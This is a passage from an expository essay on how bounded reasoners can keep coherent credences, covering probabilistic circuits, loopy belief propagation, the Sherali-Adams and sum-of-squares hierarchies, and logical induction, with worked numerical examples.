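To get the probability of A alone, the program replaces both of B's inputs with 1 and runs the same calculation, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The probability of B given A is then 0.23/0.41, or about 0.56, compared with 0.31 without any evidence. A and B are independent within each component, but they are dependent in the mixture because A is evidence for the high component, where B is likely.

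The circuit can also incorporate evidence permanently. Conditioning on A raises the weight of the high component from 0.3 to 0.27/0.41, or 0.66, and lowers the other to 0.34. Peharz shows that this always produces another circuit of the same shape that represents the exact conditional distribution. The circuit is therefore coherent over time. It would give B a probability of 0.56 if A turned out true and 0.14 if not, and the average of these, weighted by the probabilities of A and not-A, is its present 0.31.

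### What makes a circuit fast

Replacing inputs with 1 works only if the circuit is decomposable and smooth. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs of a product node share no variables. Suppose a product node multiplied two distributions over the same claim A, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Summing over both values of A gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, but replacing both inputs with 1 would give 1. In a smooth circuit, all inputs of a sum node cover the same variables. Smoothness matters less in practice, because a program can usually make a circuit smooth.

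A different property, determinism, helps a program find the single most probable world. In a deterministic circuit, at most one input of each sum node is above zero in any world, so the program can replace each sum with its largest term. Without determinism, this shortcut can fail. Suppose a sum node gives weight 0.4 to an input that assigns probability 1 to snow, and 0.3 each to two inputs that assign probability 1 to rain. The program would choose snow because its term is the largest, although rain has a probability of 0.6.

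| Property of the circuit | What it requires | What becomes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and decomposable | Inputs of a sum cover the same variables; inputs of a product share none | The probability of any combination of values, with or without evidence; means and covariances |
| Also deterministic | In any world, at most one input of each sum is above zero | The most probable world |
| Also structured-decomposable | Products over the same variables always split them the same way | Multiplying two circuits that use the same splits |

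The last property doesn't require determinism. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, combine such properties to answer causal questions. To estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, for example, one can compare patients of the same age who did and did not take it, then average over ages. This involves multiplying and dividing distributions, which an ordinary circuit can't do quickly. They also prove a general trade-off for their family of circuits, in which making a requirement of this kind stricter can only add questions that are fast to answer and can only remove circuits from the family.

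A smooth and decomposable circuit quickly gives the probability of "A and not C", and a little arithmetic gives "A or B". But no known method quickly computes the probability of every long formula, even when the circuit represents only independent fair coins, because this again amounts to counting the formula's solutions. The circuit still determines a probability for each formula that is coherent with the rest, but computing it may take too long to be useful.

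### Size

A circuit can represent any distribution over *n* yes-or-no variables, because a sum node can list all 2^*n* worlds with their probabilities. The practical question is how large the circuit must be. Zhang, Holtzen and Van den Broeck (2020), in *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic Circuits and Determinantal Point Processes*, call a model expressively efficient for a class of distributions if it can represent them at a size that grows only polynomially with *n*.

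They compare circuits with determinantal point processes, which are distributions over subsets of a collection that make sets of similar items unlikely. This is useful for choosing a varied list of films. An *n* × *n* table of numbers specifies such a distribution over *n* items, and calculating with it is fast, but some of these distributions have no compact form in certain classes of circuits. However, determinantal point processes can never make one item's presence raise the probability of another's, which the circuit for A and B does with just two components.

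Accepting an approximate copy doesn't remove the problem, because Leland and Choi proved that close copies are NP-hard to find. Their proof covers smooth and decomposable circuits because these can compute marginals (the probabilities of partial assignments) quickly. Closeness here means a small total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any claim.

They also show that making a circuit deterministic can make it impractically large. The deterministic version of the circuit for A and B is no bigger than the original. It splits on A, with weight 0.41 on "A is true and B has probability 0.56" and weight 0.59 on "A is false and B has probability 0.14". A harder case uses an *n*-by-*n* grid of zeros and ones, where a row or column passes if its number of ones is divisible by three. The grid qualifies if an odd number of rows pass or an odd number of columns pass.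 A decomposable circuit of size O(*n*²) can represent a distribution over the qualifying grids by mixing a part that checks rows with a part that checks columns.

Some grids meet both conditions, so both parts give them a positive probability, which can't happen in a deterministic circuit. Leland and Choi prove that every deterministic, decomposable circuit within a total variation distance of just under 1/16 of this distribution has size exponential in *n*, or 2^Ω(*n*). This holds whether or not P = NP. A learning program that produces only small deterministic circuits therefore can't get that close to the distribution, however much training data it has.

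### Circuits and neural networks on real data

Few people need a distribution over grids with this property, so the theorems leave open how much circuits lose in practice. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, trained much larger circuits than before by replacing full tables of weights with sparse, regular ones. They compared them with diffusion models, neural networks that generate data by gradually removing noise. Lower scores are better:

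| Data | Measure | Best circuit | Best diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, by character | Bits per character | 1.57 | At most 1.47 |
| Text, by word fragment | Perplexity | 190 | At most 40 |
| Small photographs (32 × 32 pixels) | Bits per color value | 4.62 | 3.72 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so the circuit left far more uncertainty about the next word fragment. It did better when predicting single characters, where it roughly matched another diffusion model and generated text about 200 times faster. These diffusion models are much weaker than today's large language models, so the gap on language is wider than the table suggests.

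Part of the loss comes from the way circuits represent dependence. In the circuit for A and B, the two variables are linked only through the choice between two components, so A can carry at most one bit of information about B (the actual figure is about 0.15 bits). In general, a sum node with *h* components can carry at most log₂ *h* bits between two groups of variables that are independent within each component. The character model is a hidden Markov model, a chain in which each character depends on a hidden state. It has 2^19 states, so under the model, the text before any point carries at most 19 bits of information about the text after it. At 1.57 bits per character, this is the information in about twelve characters.

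Circuits also capture less dependence between variables than their size allows. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained circuits of different sizes on pieces of small photographs and measured how much dependence between parts of a picture each one captured. Doubling the number of hidden states raises the most a circuit can capture by one bit, but the amount actually captured rose by only 0.23 bits on average. The largest circuit could have captured 11 bits and captured 3.62 on average, while the data contained at least 8.37.

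A better training method might therefore recover some of the loss without relaxing any restriction. Shao and Liu prove that if all the hidden states start out identical, the usual training methods never make them differ, and the circuit learns no dependence between variables. Choosing a better tree of variables and better starting values improved their 1,024-state circuit almost as much as doubling the number of states from 512 had.

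*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found two limitations of circuits on language that better training alone wouldn't fix. A circuit predicts the next word by averaging a set of fixed distributions. A Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, adds up scores for each word, then converts the totals into probabilities. Suppose one clue in the text favors animals and another favors four-letter words. Adding scores concentrates the probability on words like "bear" that fit both clues, while averaging spreads it over words that fit either.

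An experiment tested this by swapping the output steps of small hidden Markov models and small Transformers. A hidden Markov model that added scores did about as well as a Transformer on a small collection of news text, though it was no longer a circuit. On a larger collection, it did worse than the ordinary Transformer but better than a Transformer that had to average.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the fixed order in which a circuit combines variables. A Transformer can choose which earlier words to connect for each text. Commonly used circuits combine variables according to the same tree for every text, and they do badly when the dependencies in the data don't match that tree. Decomposable circuits that aren't tied to a single tree can represent more, but nobody has found an effective way to train them.

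Circuits do better on tables of data. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a tree-structured circuit by Scassola and colleagues that matches or beats diffusion models at generating realistic tables, using a fraction of the computation. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a circuit-based method reconstructed tables with missing entries better than every competing method on 18 of 20 datasets. All but one of the methods had been trained on complete data, so the comparison favored models that can handle gaps without training on them. But gaps are common in medical records and surveys, and a circuit handles them exactly by replacing the missing inputs with 1.

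### Loosening the restrictions

Several researchers have tried to make circuits more expressive without losing fast, exact answers. In *Probabilistic Neural Circuits*, Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) puts the variables in a fixed order and lets a neural network set the weights of each sum node from the values of earlier variables. The result is still a single joint distribution, so exact answers can't conflict, but only questions that follow the order are sure to be fast. If age comes before test results and test results before diagnosis, the model can quickly predict a diagnosis from everything before it, but it may not be able to infer age from diagnosis as quickly.

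Generating circuits store a distribution as a polynomial. For the circuit with claims A and B, it would be 0.23*ab* + 0.18*a* + 0.08*b* + 0.51, where each coefficient is the probability of one world. Generating circuits can represent determinantal point processes compactly. Agarwal and Bläser (2024), in *Probabilistic Generating Circuits—Demystified*, prove that this extra power comes from negative weights, which let a circuit subtract one distribution from another, rather than from the polynomial form. They convert any generating circuit for yes-or-no variables into a circuit that is ordinary except for its negative weights, with only a polynomial increase in size. For variables with four values, computing marginals quickly in a generating circuit would imply P = NP.

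Circuits with negative weights can avoid this second problem, but their outputs are no longer guaranteed to be probabilities. For example, if a circuit gives weight 1.5 to a distribution where A has probability 0.2, and weight −0.5 to one where A has probability 0.9, the weights sum to one, but the "probability" of A is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. The designer has to make sure that this never happens, and Agarwal and Bläser show that it is hard to decide whether a given circuit can produce negative probabilities.

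*Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) divides the space of possible data into regions around center points and uses a different part of the circuit in each. The boundaries between regions usually slant, which prevents exact calculation. For example, whether a point lies below the line *x* + *y* = 1 depends on both coordinates together, so the circuit can't sum over *x* and *y* in separate parts.

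They offer two ways around this. The regions can follow the circuit's division of the variables, which restores exact answers but rules out many useful shapes. Or the program can fit one box around each region and another inside it, which gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on every probability. But a user who needs single numbers and takes the midpoint of each range may end up with incoherent credences.

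### Coherent answers from a wrong model

A restricted model also has a fixed vocabulary, because someone has to choose its variables before training. Adding a variable later means changing the circuit and retraining it. A system could instead build a small model for each new question, but then the models might be inconsistent with each other.

The model's answers can also be badly wrong about the variables it does include, because exact calculation preserves any errors in the model. Peharz, a strong advocate of circuits, warns of "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that every inference from a model is worthless if the model differs too much from reality.

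Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and each of ten news sites reports a closure with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.4 if it is open. A simple model with a treewidth of 1 treats the reports as independent, given the state of the bridge. If all ten sites report a closure, each report doubles the odds that the bridge is closed, so the model gives odds of 1,024 to 1, a credence of about 0.999. But if nine of the sites copy the tenth, the ten reports provide only as much evidence as one, and the right credence is 2/3.

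The model is perfectly coherent, but its expected Brier score in this situation is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the correct probability and 0.25 for an answer of 50%. More training data wouldn't help, because 0.8 and 0.4 are already correct for every site and the error comes from the model's structure. A circuit with an extra hidden variable for the shared source could fix it, but the designer or the learning program would first have to discover that the variable is needed.

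### A guarantee that is easy to check

The best defense of restricted models is that people can check their properties. A program can confirm that a circuit is smooth and decomposable and has no negative weights just by inspecting its nodes. Nobody has a comparably fast way to certify that two flexible conditional models are compatible. Exact calculation also makes errors easier to trace. If a circuit gives a wrong answer, the error is in the model, whereas a wrong answer from an approximate method may come from the model or the calculation.

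Fast marginals also make the model easier to test. The bridge model implies that any two sites will both report a closure 40% of the time. They actually do so 60% of the time, because they always agree. A short record of past reports would expose the mistake, and the same kind of check works for any pair of variables in a circuit.

I find this defense convincing for small models, but less so for large ones.

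Nobody can list the dependencies that a hidden Markov model with half a million states has missed, even though its structure is open to inspection. Shao and Liu needed a separate neural network just to estimate how much dependence their circuits had missed. Checking pairs of variables requires a record of outcomes and can miss errors that involve many variables at once.

Inconsistent beliefs sometimes reveal an error without such a record. If a reasoner has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, at least one of those credences must change, and we can tell this before anyone knows whether the claim is true. The bridge model's 0.999 is consistent with the 0.001 it assigns to the bridge being open, and none of its other answers contradict either number.

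## How much does it help to be consistent only within small groups of beliefs?

Suppose someone is certain that any two of Ann, Ben and Cara will make different choices about coming to the meeting, and has a credence of 0.5 that each of them will come. These beliefs are inconsistent only when all three people are considered together. The beliefs about Ann and Ben form a proper distribution, with 0.5 on "only Ann" and 0.5 on "only Ben". So do the beliefs about the other two pairs, and any two of these distributions agree on the probability that the person they share will come.

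But at most two of the three pairs can differ, so no joint distribution fits all these beliefs. The bettor is guaranteed a profit of 1/3 per unit staked, thirty times what the language model's credences about the stock would yield.

### The marginal and local polytopes

Keep each person's credence at 0.5, and let $d_{AB}$ be the credence that Ann and Ben differ, with $d_{BC}$ and $d_{AC}$ for the other pairs. The three numbers are a point in a cube, and every point in the cube is consistent pair by pair. A coherent point must also satisfy

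$$d_{AB} + d_{BC} + d_{AC} \le 2, \qquad d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC},$$

and the two other versions of the second condition. The second condition holds because if Ann and Cara differ, Ben must differ from one of them. Together the conditions cut the cube down to a tetrahedron with a third of its volume, so three pair beliefs chosen at random would be incoherent two times out of three.

The same two regions exist for any number of variables. Each point in them is a list of credences, one for each value of every variable and one for each combination of values of every pair of related variables. The marginal polytope contains exactly the coherent lists, which are those that come from some joint distribution. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) explains that the local polytope is larger because it requires only that summing a pair's credences over one variable gives the credences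 for the other. The local polytope has few conditions, roughly in proportion to the number of variables and pairs, but nobody knows a manageable list of conditions for the marginal polytope in general.

The two regions are the same if the related pairs form no loops. Given one table for Ann and Ben and another for Ben and Cara, a program can draw Ann's choice, then Ben's given Ann's, then Cara's given Ben's. This produces a joint distribution that fits both tables. A third table, for Ann and Cara, closes a loop and may clash with the other two. But loops don't always lead to incoherence. *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013) mentions perfect matchings, such as assigning five workers to five jobs. The conditions for a perfect matching contain many loops, but any table of worker-job credences whose rows and columns all sum to one is coherent.

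### Loopy belief propagation

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl developed, calculates credences exactly on a network without loops. For each pair of neighboring variables *t* and *s*, the program calculates a "message", a summary of what the part of the network beyond *t* implies about *s*:

$$m_{t\to s}(x_s) \;\propto\; \sum_{x_t} \psi_{st}(x_s,x_t)\,\psi_t(x_t)\prod_{u \ne s} m_{u\to t}(x_t).$$

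Here $\psi_t$ is the evidence about *t* alone, $\psi_{st}$ is the table that links *s* and *t*, and *u* runs over the other neighbors of *t*. The credence for a variable is its own evidence times all its incoming messages, scaled to sum to one. Loopy belief propagation repeats the same updates on a network with loops until the messages stop changing, which may never happen.

Evidence can travel around a loop and be counted again as if it were new. Suppose A, B and C form a ring in which each table favors agreement by 9 to 1. The only evidence favors A by 2 to 1, so the right credence in A is 2/3, but loopy belief propagation gives 0.87. If the tables favor agreement by only 3 to 2, it gives 0.669, which is almost exact. In a ring of ten claims with the original 9-to-1 tables, it gives 0.70. The method therefore does well unless the loop is short and its links are strong.

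*Graph Zeta Function in the Bethe Free Energy and Loopy Belief Propagation* (2010) reports that loopy belief propagation often gives good approximations, and engineers use it to decode error-correcting codes. The usual explanation for why it works is that the points where it settles correspond to the stationary points of a quantity called the Bethe free energy. Minimizing the exact free energy over all joint distributions would give the right answer. Minimizing the Bethe free energy means searching the local polytope instead, and estimating the entropy (total uncertainty) of the joint distribution from single variables and pairs.

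*Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities* (2011) points out that the estimated entropy can be negative, which is impossible for a real entropy. Suppose four claims are either all true or all false, with equal probability. The estimate starts with one bit of uncertainty for each claim, then subtracts one bit of shared information for each of the six pairs, which gives −2 bits when the true entropy is 1 bit.

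The method can also converge on credences that match no joint distribution. Suppose the tables favor A = B by 4 to 1, B = C by 4 to 1, and A ≠ C by 4 to 1. Loopy belief propagation gives each of these relations a credence of 0.8. At most two of them can hold at once, so the three credences should sum to at most 2, but they sum to 2.4. A bettor can make 0.13 per unit staked. The exact calculation gives each relation 0.65. Both methods give A, B and C credences of 0.5, so a user who asked only about single claims would not notice the inconsistency.

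Any locally consistent set of credences without zeros, coherent or not, is a resting point of the method for some joint distribution.

### Larger groups

One remedy is to check larger groups, which the Sherali-Adams hierarchy does in levels. *Semialgebraic Proofs and Efficient Algorithm Design* describes level *k* as requiring a distribution for every group of at most *k* variables, where any two distributions must agree about the variables they share. For any fixed *k*, a linear program can find such distributions in time polynomial in the number of variables. With *n* variables, about *n* levels are always enough for full coherence.

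The exponent of the polynomial grows with *k*, so the amount of computation rises quickly as the groups get larger. For 100 yes-or-no variables, the tables for all pairs have 19,800 entries in total, and the tables for all triples have 1.3 million. Groups of five need 2.4 billion entries, and groups of ten need about 1.8 × 10^16.

Level 3 is enough to rule out the beliefs about Ann, Ben and Cara, but it works less well with more people. *Subexponential LPs Approximate Max-Cut* (Hopkins, Schramm and Trevisan, 2019) extends the example to a large group in which every pair is certain to differ. With 100 people, at most 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs (50.5%) can differ, which happens when 50 come and 50 stay away. Yet level 3 allows a credence of 2/3 that each pair differs, however many people there are.

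The sum-of-squares method adds a different kind of condition. Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, define a pseudo-distribution of degree *ℓ* by the averages it assigns to polynomials of degree at most *ℓ*. The averages must add in the usual way, the average of the constant 1 must be 1, and the average of a square must never be negative. To apply this to the meeting, let $x_A$ be 1 if Ann comes and −1 if she doesn't, and likewise for the others. If two people are certain to differ, the product of their variables averages −1, so

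$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left[(x_A + x_B + x_C)^2\right] = 3 + 2(-1-1-1) = -3.$$

A square can't have a negative average, so degree 2 already rules these beliefs out, although it uses only information about pairs. If every pair in a group of *n* people differs with probability *d*, the same calculation gives $d \le n/(2(n-1))$. The table shows the highest credence that each check allows for every pair to differ:

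| Check | 3 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 | 1 |
| Every triple (Sherali-Adams level 3) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Sum-of-squares, degree 2 | 0.75 | 0.505 |
| Full coherence | 0.667 | 0.505 |

For three people, degree 2 is looser than checking triples, but for 100 people it is exact, because one square can involve everyone at once. A degree-*ℓ* sum-of-squares calculation on *n* variables takes time $n^{O(\ell)}$, and if the variables are yes-or-no, degree 2*n* gives full coherence.

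### Beliefs for a limited observer

Barak and Steurer prove that, under a mild condition, for any set of equations there is either a pseudo-distribution of degree *ℓ* that satisfies the equations or a sum-of-squares proof of degree *ℓ* that they have no solution. The derivation of −3 above is a proof of this kind. A pseudo-distribution is therefore a set of beliefs that no sufficiently simple proof contradicts, which suggests a standard of consistency for a reasoner that can find only simple proofs.

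Barak's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* develops the idea with a hidden group of mutual friends. Suppose that most pairs of people in a network of 10,000 are friends with probability 1/2, but a secret group of 40 are all friends with each other. The list of friendships determines who is in the group, so someone with unlimited time would give each person a credence of 0 or 1. Someone with little time might start at 0.4% for everyone. If a person has 5,100 friends, about 100 more than average, the credence for that person should roughly double. If two people are not friends, the credence that both belong to the group should be 0.

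More computation sharpens these credences without any new evidence. In their 2016 lecture notes, *Proofs, beliefs, and algorithms through the lens of sum-of-squares*, Barak and Steurer picture the method starting with the same credence that each person is in the hidden group, then converging on the actual members as it makes its credences consistent with stronger proof systems. The observer may even have sensible credences about a group that doesn't exist, which Barak compares to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. An observer who can't tell whether the network contains the group still needs some credence that a given person belongs to it.

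Barak presents this as the beginning of a theory and says a fuller one is "still waiting to be discovered". Juba (2019) tries to put it to use in *Polynomial-Time Probabilistic Reasoning with Partial Observations via Implicit Learning in Probability Logics*, which proposes low-degree sum-of-squares as a logic for drawing conclusions from incomplete observations.

### Bettors who can handle only a few claims

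*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes local consistency in terms of betting. A bettor may use at most *k* claims at a time, linked by some rule of inference. With two claims, the bettor can exploit a mismatch between a claim and its negation, or between two wordings of the same claim. With three, the bettor can also compare "A and B" with its parts.

Arbitrage profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and Dragonevskiy applies this to each group separately. The limited bettor's best profit is the largest such distance for any one group, so no profit is possible exactly when every group is coherent. For a fixed *k*, the number of groups is polynomial in the number of claims. A thousand claims have about 166 million triples, which a computer can check. Raising *k* can only increase the profit, and the check becomes NP-complete when the bettor may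 use every claim. (Dragonevskiy also trains language models against such bettors, while logical induction sets an endless sequence of them against a reasoner's credences.)

This check is weaker than Sherali-Adams because it doesn't compare the groups with each other. Suppose someone is certain that Ann and Ben will make the same choice, that Ben and Cara will, that Cara and Dan will, and that Ann and Dan will differ. Any three of these claims can be true together, so a bettor limited to three claims can't guarantee a profit. But Sherali-Adams level 3 requires a distribution for Ann, Ben and Cara and another for Ann, Cara and Dan, and the two must agree about Ann and Cara, even if the person has never stated a credence about that pair. They can't agree, because Ann and Cara always match under the first distribution and never match under the second.

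A bettor who can use all four claims makes 1/4 per unit staked. For a longer ring of *n* such certainties, the bettor needs all *n* claims and makes only 1/*n*, so a contradiction that takes longer to find this way also costs less per unit staked.

Checking small groups is fast only if the list of claims is reasonably short. Each four-value test that Emerson used is also small, but a compact model can require exponentially many of them.

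Repairing only local inconsistencies still improves accuracy. The local polytope contains every possible world, so the geometric argument for accuracy dominance works there too. Dragonevskiy proves that moving credences to the nearest point in any such region lowers their total Brier score in every world by at least the squared distance moved. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, enforcing consistency within triples would lower each of the three credences from 1 to 2/3. If two pairs differ, the total score falls from 1 to 0.67, and if none do, from 3 to 1.33.

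### Chains of inference

Consistency within small groups of beliefs can give a useful guarantee about long arguments. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.98 that a storm will hit, and 0.99 in each of five conditionals that lead from the storm to a late delivery. The first is "if the storm hits, the bridge will close", which is false only if the storm hits and the bridge stays open. The delivery can be on time only if at least one of the six premises is false. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their probabilities of being false, 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.07, so a coherent credence in a late delivery must be at least 0.93.

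Dragonevskiy extends this classical result to credences that are only roughly coherent. Let $q(\psi_0)$ be the credence in the starting claim and $q(\psi_n)$ the credence in the conclusion after *n* steps. If each step uses at most *m* other premises, each with a doubt of at most $\epsilon$, and may break the rule by at most $\delta$, then

$$1 - q(\psi_n) \le (1 - q(\psi_0)) + n(m\epsilon + \delta).$$

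With a $\delta$ of 0.005, the lower limit for the late delivery falls from 0.93 to 0.905. Errors add up rather than compound, but in a long enough chain the lower limit still falls to zero and so rules out no probability. This happens after 98 steps even if none of them has an error.

Each step involves only three claims, so checking triples can enforce the rule along the whole chain, but only if the reasoner has a credence in every intermediate claim. Suppose it has never considered the bridge or anything else between the storm and the delivery, and gives a late delivery a credence of only 0.80. A bettor then needs all seven claims (the storm, the five conditionals and the delivery) to exploit the gap of 0.13, and makes about 0.019 per unit staked.

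Dragonevskiy also says that overconfidence in a conclusion creates an opportunity for arbitrage, but the inequality doesn't support this because it sets only a lower limit. A credence of 0.99 in a late delivery is coherent with these premises, since the delivery might be late for some other reason. A bettor could exploit overconfidence in the claim that the storm will hit and all five conditionals are true, because that can't be more likely than the storm alone. Local consistency therefore stops a reasoner from doubting a conclusion much more than its premises allow, but not from believing it too strongly.

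### Conflicts spread over many claims

Checking small groups of beliefs works worst when a conflict is spread thinly over a large network. Suppose many people each choose between two options, and each person is randomly linked to the same number of others. If everyone has enough links, barely more than half of the linked pairs can make different choices. *Sherali–Adams Strikes Back* (O'Donnell and Schramm, 2018) describes a theorem of Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev that checking even very large groups may not reveal this limit. Distributions over groups as large as some small power of the number of people can agree wherever they overlap and still give an average credence of 0.99 that linked people differ. This is possible because short loops are rare in such a network, so a small group usually looks like a tree, in which every linked pair can differ.

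This conflict exposes the reasoner to large betting losses, unlike the one in a long ring. If at most 51% of linked pairs can differ, a bettor who sells the reasoner equal bets that each pair differs collects 0.99 and pays out at most 0.51 per unit staked, for a profit of at least 0.48. Somewhat larger groups may not help with other kinds of constraint either. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) proves that whenever the most basic linear program overestimates how many constraints can hold, there are larger problems, with *N* variables, on which groups of size proportional to log *N*/log log *N* do almost as badly.

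O'Donnell and Schramm prove that when each of $n$ people has millions of links, requiring consistency within groups of about $n^{1/3}$ people lowers the claimed share of linked pairs that differ from 0.99 to 0.51. For a billion people, those are groups of a thousand, each with $2^{1000}$ combinations of choices. It takes much less computation to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the links, which gives an upper limit on the share of linked pairs that can differ. For these networks, that limit is close to the true maximum. A reasoner that can do only a little checking may therefore do better to use some of it on a few tests that involve every claim at once.

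Conflicts like this matter most when someone has to act on all the beliefs together. A user who asks about one linked pair gets one overconfident answer, but a planner needs a complete set of choices, which the local distributions don't supply. Drawing each person's choice separately makes only half the pairs differ. Hopkins and colleagues analyze a better procedure, which draws one person's choice, updates the distributions for everyone else, and repeats. After *t* draws, the average dependence between two people picked at random is at most about $1/\sqrt{t}$. If linked people are also nearly independent by then, the program can safely draw the rest separately. But each draw shrinks every group by one, so groups of 20 become groups of 10 after ten draws. They prove that groups whose size is any fixed positive power of *n*, however small, are enough to guarantee an improvement on the simple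 method's worst case in any network.

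## Can a reasoner begin incoherent and become coherent as it thinks?

The checks described so far apply to a fixed set of credences, but a reasoner with limited computation can usually keep thinking, and its credences might become more coherent as it does. Mathematics is a good place to study this because a reasoner can settle many mathematical questions by thinking alone.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether this is true, so a coherent reasoner must give it a credence of 1 or 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should presumably give it a credence of about 10%.

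A logical inductor is a process that keeps revising its credences in the sentences of a formal language so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can profit from them without limit. A logical inductor for arithmetic is never fully coherent, but its credences approach coherent ones over time.

### Coherence that arrives too late

No program can compute coherent credences for all of arithmetic, so earlier researchers looked for coherent credences that a program could approach by endless revision. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set in 2013. For example, if every number has some property, a reasoner with these credences becomes certain of the general claim as it sees more cases. But Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program can approach these credences, even by endless revision.

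In 2012, Abram Demski proposed a way to assign credences that a program can approximate. His method builds a complete theory of arithmetic at random. A computer runs randomly chosen programs, with short ones more likely, and treats their outputs as lists of claims. It adds each list to the theory if the list is consistent with what is already there. A sentence's credence is the probability that it ends up in the theory. Nobody can carry out all the consistency checks in finite time, but a program can produce estimates that converge on these credences.

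Convergence doesn't constrain the estimates along the way. Suppose a reasoner wants to predict the output of a slow program. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that the reasoner's credences could be arbitrary until it has run the program, then jump to 0 or 1. Until then, it might be certain both that the output is 0 and that the output is 1. Its credences would still be coherent in the limit, but they would be useless for prediction.

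They therefore added a condition about patterns. Suppose a fast program lists groups of three sentences, and exactly one sentence in each group is provably true. The reasoner's credences in the *n*th group, at the *n*th revision, must sum to nearly 1 once *n* is large, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. They modified Demski's method to meet this condition. Logical induction, published in the same year, implies it and many others.

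### A market in sentences

A logical inductor's credences are prices in an imaginary market that opens every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A "deductive process" releases theorems. On day *n*, it might release every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

The bettors are programs called traders. On day *n*, a trader has time polynomial in *n* to produce a strategy for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. The size of an order may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

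Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one in Goldbach's conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has released "1 + 1 = 2", these holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader makes at least 53 cents either way.

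In general, let $P_i(\phi)$ be the price of sentence $\phi$ on day *i*, let $b_i(\phi)$ be the number of shares the trader buys (negative for a sale), and let $W(\phi)$ be 1 if $\phi$ is true in world *W* and 0 if not. The trader's net worth on day *n* in that world is

$$\sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\phi} b_i(\phi)\,\bigl(W(\phi) - P_i(\phi)\bigr).$$

A world is plausible on day *n* if the theorems released so far don't rule it out by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the trader's net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The trader can then make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. These gains are like the bettor's profit from a Dutch book, added up over days. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

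Suppose a sentence and its negation both cost 60 cents every day. A trader can repeat the simplest Dutch book by selling one share of each every day. It gains 20 cents a day, so after 1,000 days it is $200 ahead and has never been behind. A logical inductor therefore can't keep these prices forever.

If the prices vary, a trader that always sells could lose money on days when they sum to less than $1. A safer trader sells nothing when the sum is $1.10 or less, one share of each when it is $1.20 or more, and a gradually increasing fraction of a share in between. It never loses money, and it gains at least 20 cents each day the sum is $1.20 or more, so there can be only finitely many such days. The same reasoning works for smaller gaps and for prices that are too low, so the sum must converge to $1.

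This trader doesn't need to know whether the sentence is true, or even what it means. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons the method works. Many forecasting methods combine the predictions of several experts, but a trader can contribute just by spotting one kind of inconsistency in the combined prices.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

It isn't obvious that any computable market can resist every polynomial-time trader at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can by constructing it.

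The algorithm begins with a list of all the traders. No general test shows whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list contains every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and the algorithm stops each program when its time is up. The *k*th trader joins the market on day *k*, so the algorithm handles finitely many traders on any day.

The algorithm then limits what the traders can lose. For each whole number *b*, it makes a version of each trader with a budget of *b* dollars. It scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget in a world not yet ruled out. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

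Next, the algorithm adds all these versions into one combined trader, weighting the *k*th trader's *b*-dollar version by $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the combined trader can lose at most $2 from the losing versions. If any single trader could make unlimited gains, the combined trader would too.

The algorithm now has to find prices that defeat only the combined trader. Let $V(\phi)$ be a trial price, and let $T_\phi(V)$ be the number of shares in $\phi$ that the combined trader would buy at the trial prices. The algorithm considers the adjustment

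$$V(\phi) \;\to\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T_\phi(V))\bigr),$$

which raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell. Because the orders depend continuously on the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

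A computer can't always find these prices exactly, but it can search for rational prices close enough that the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day *n*. Its total gain over all days is then at most $1. The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, so no trader on the list does.

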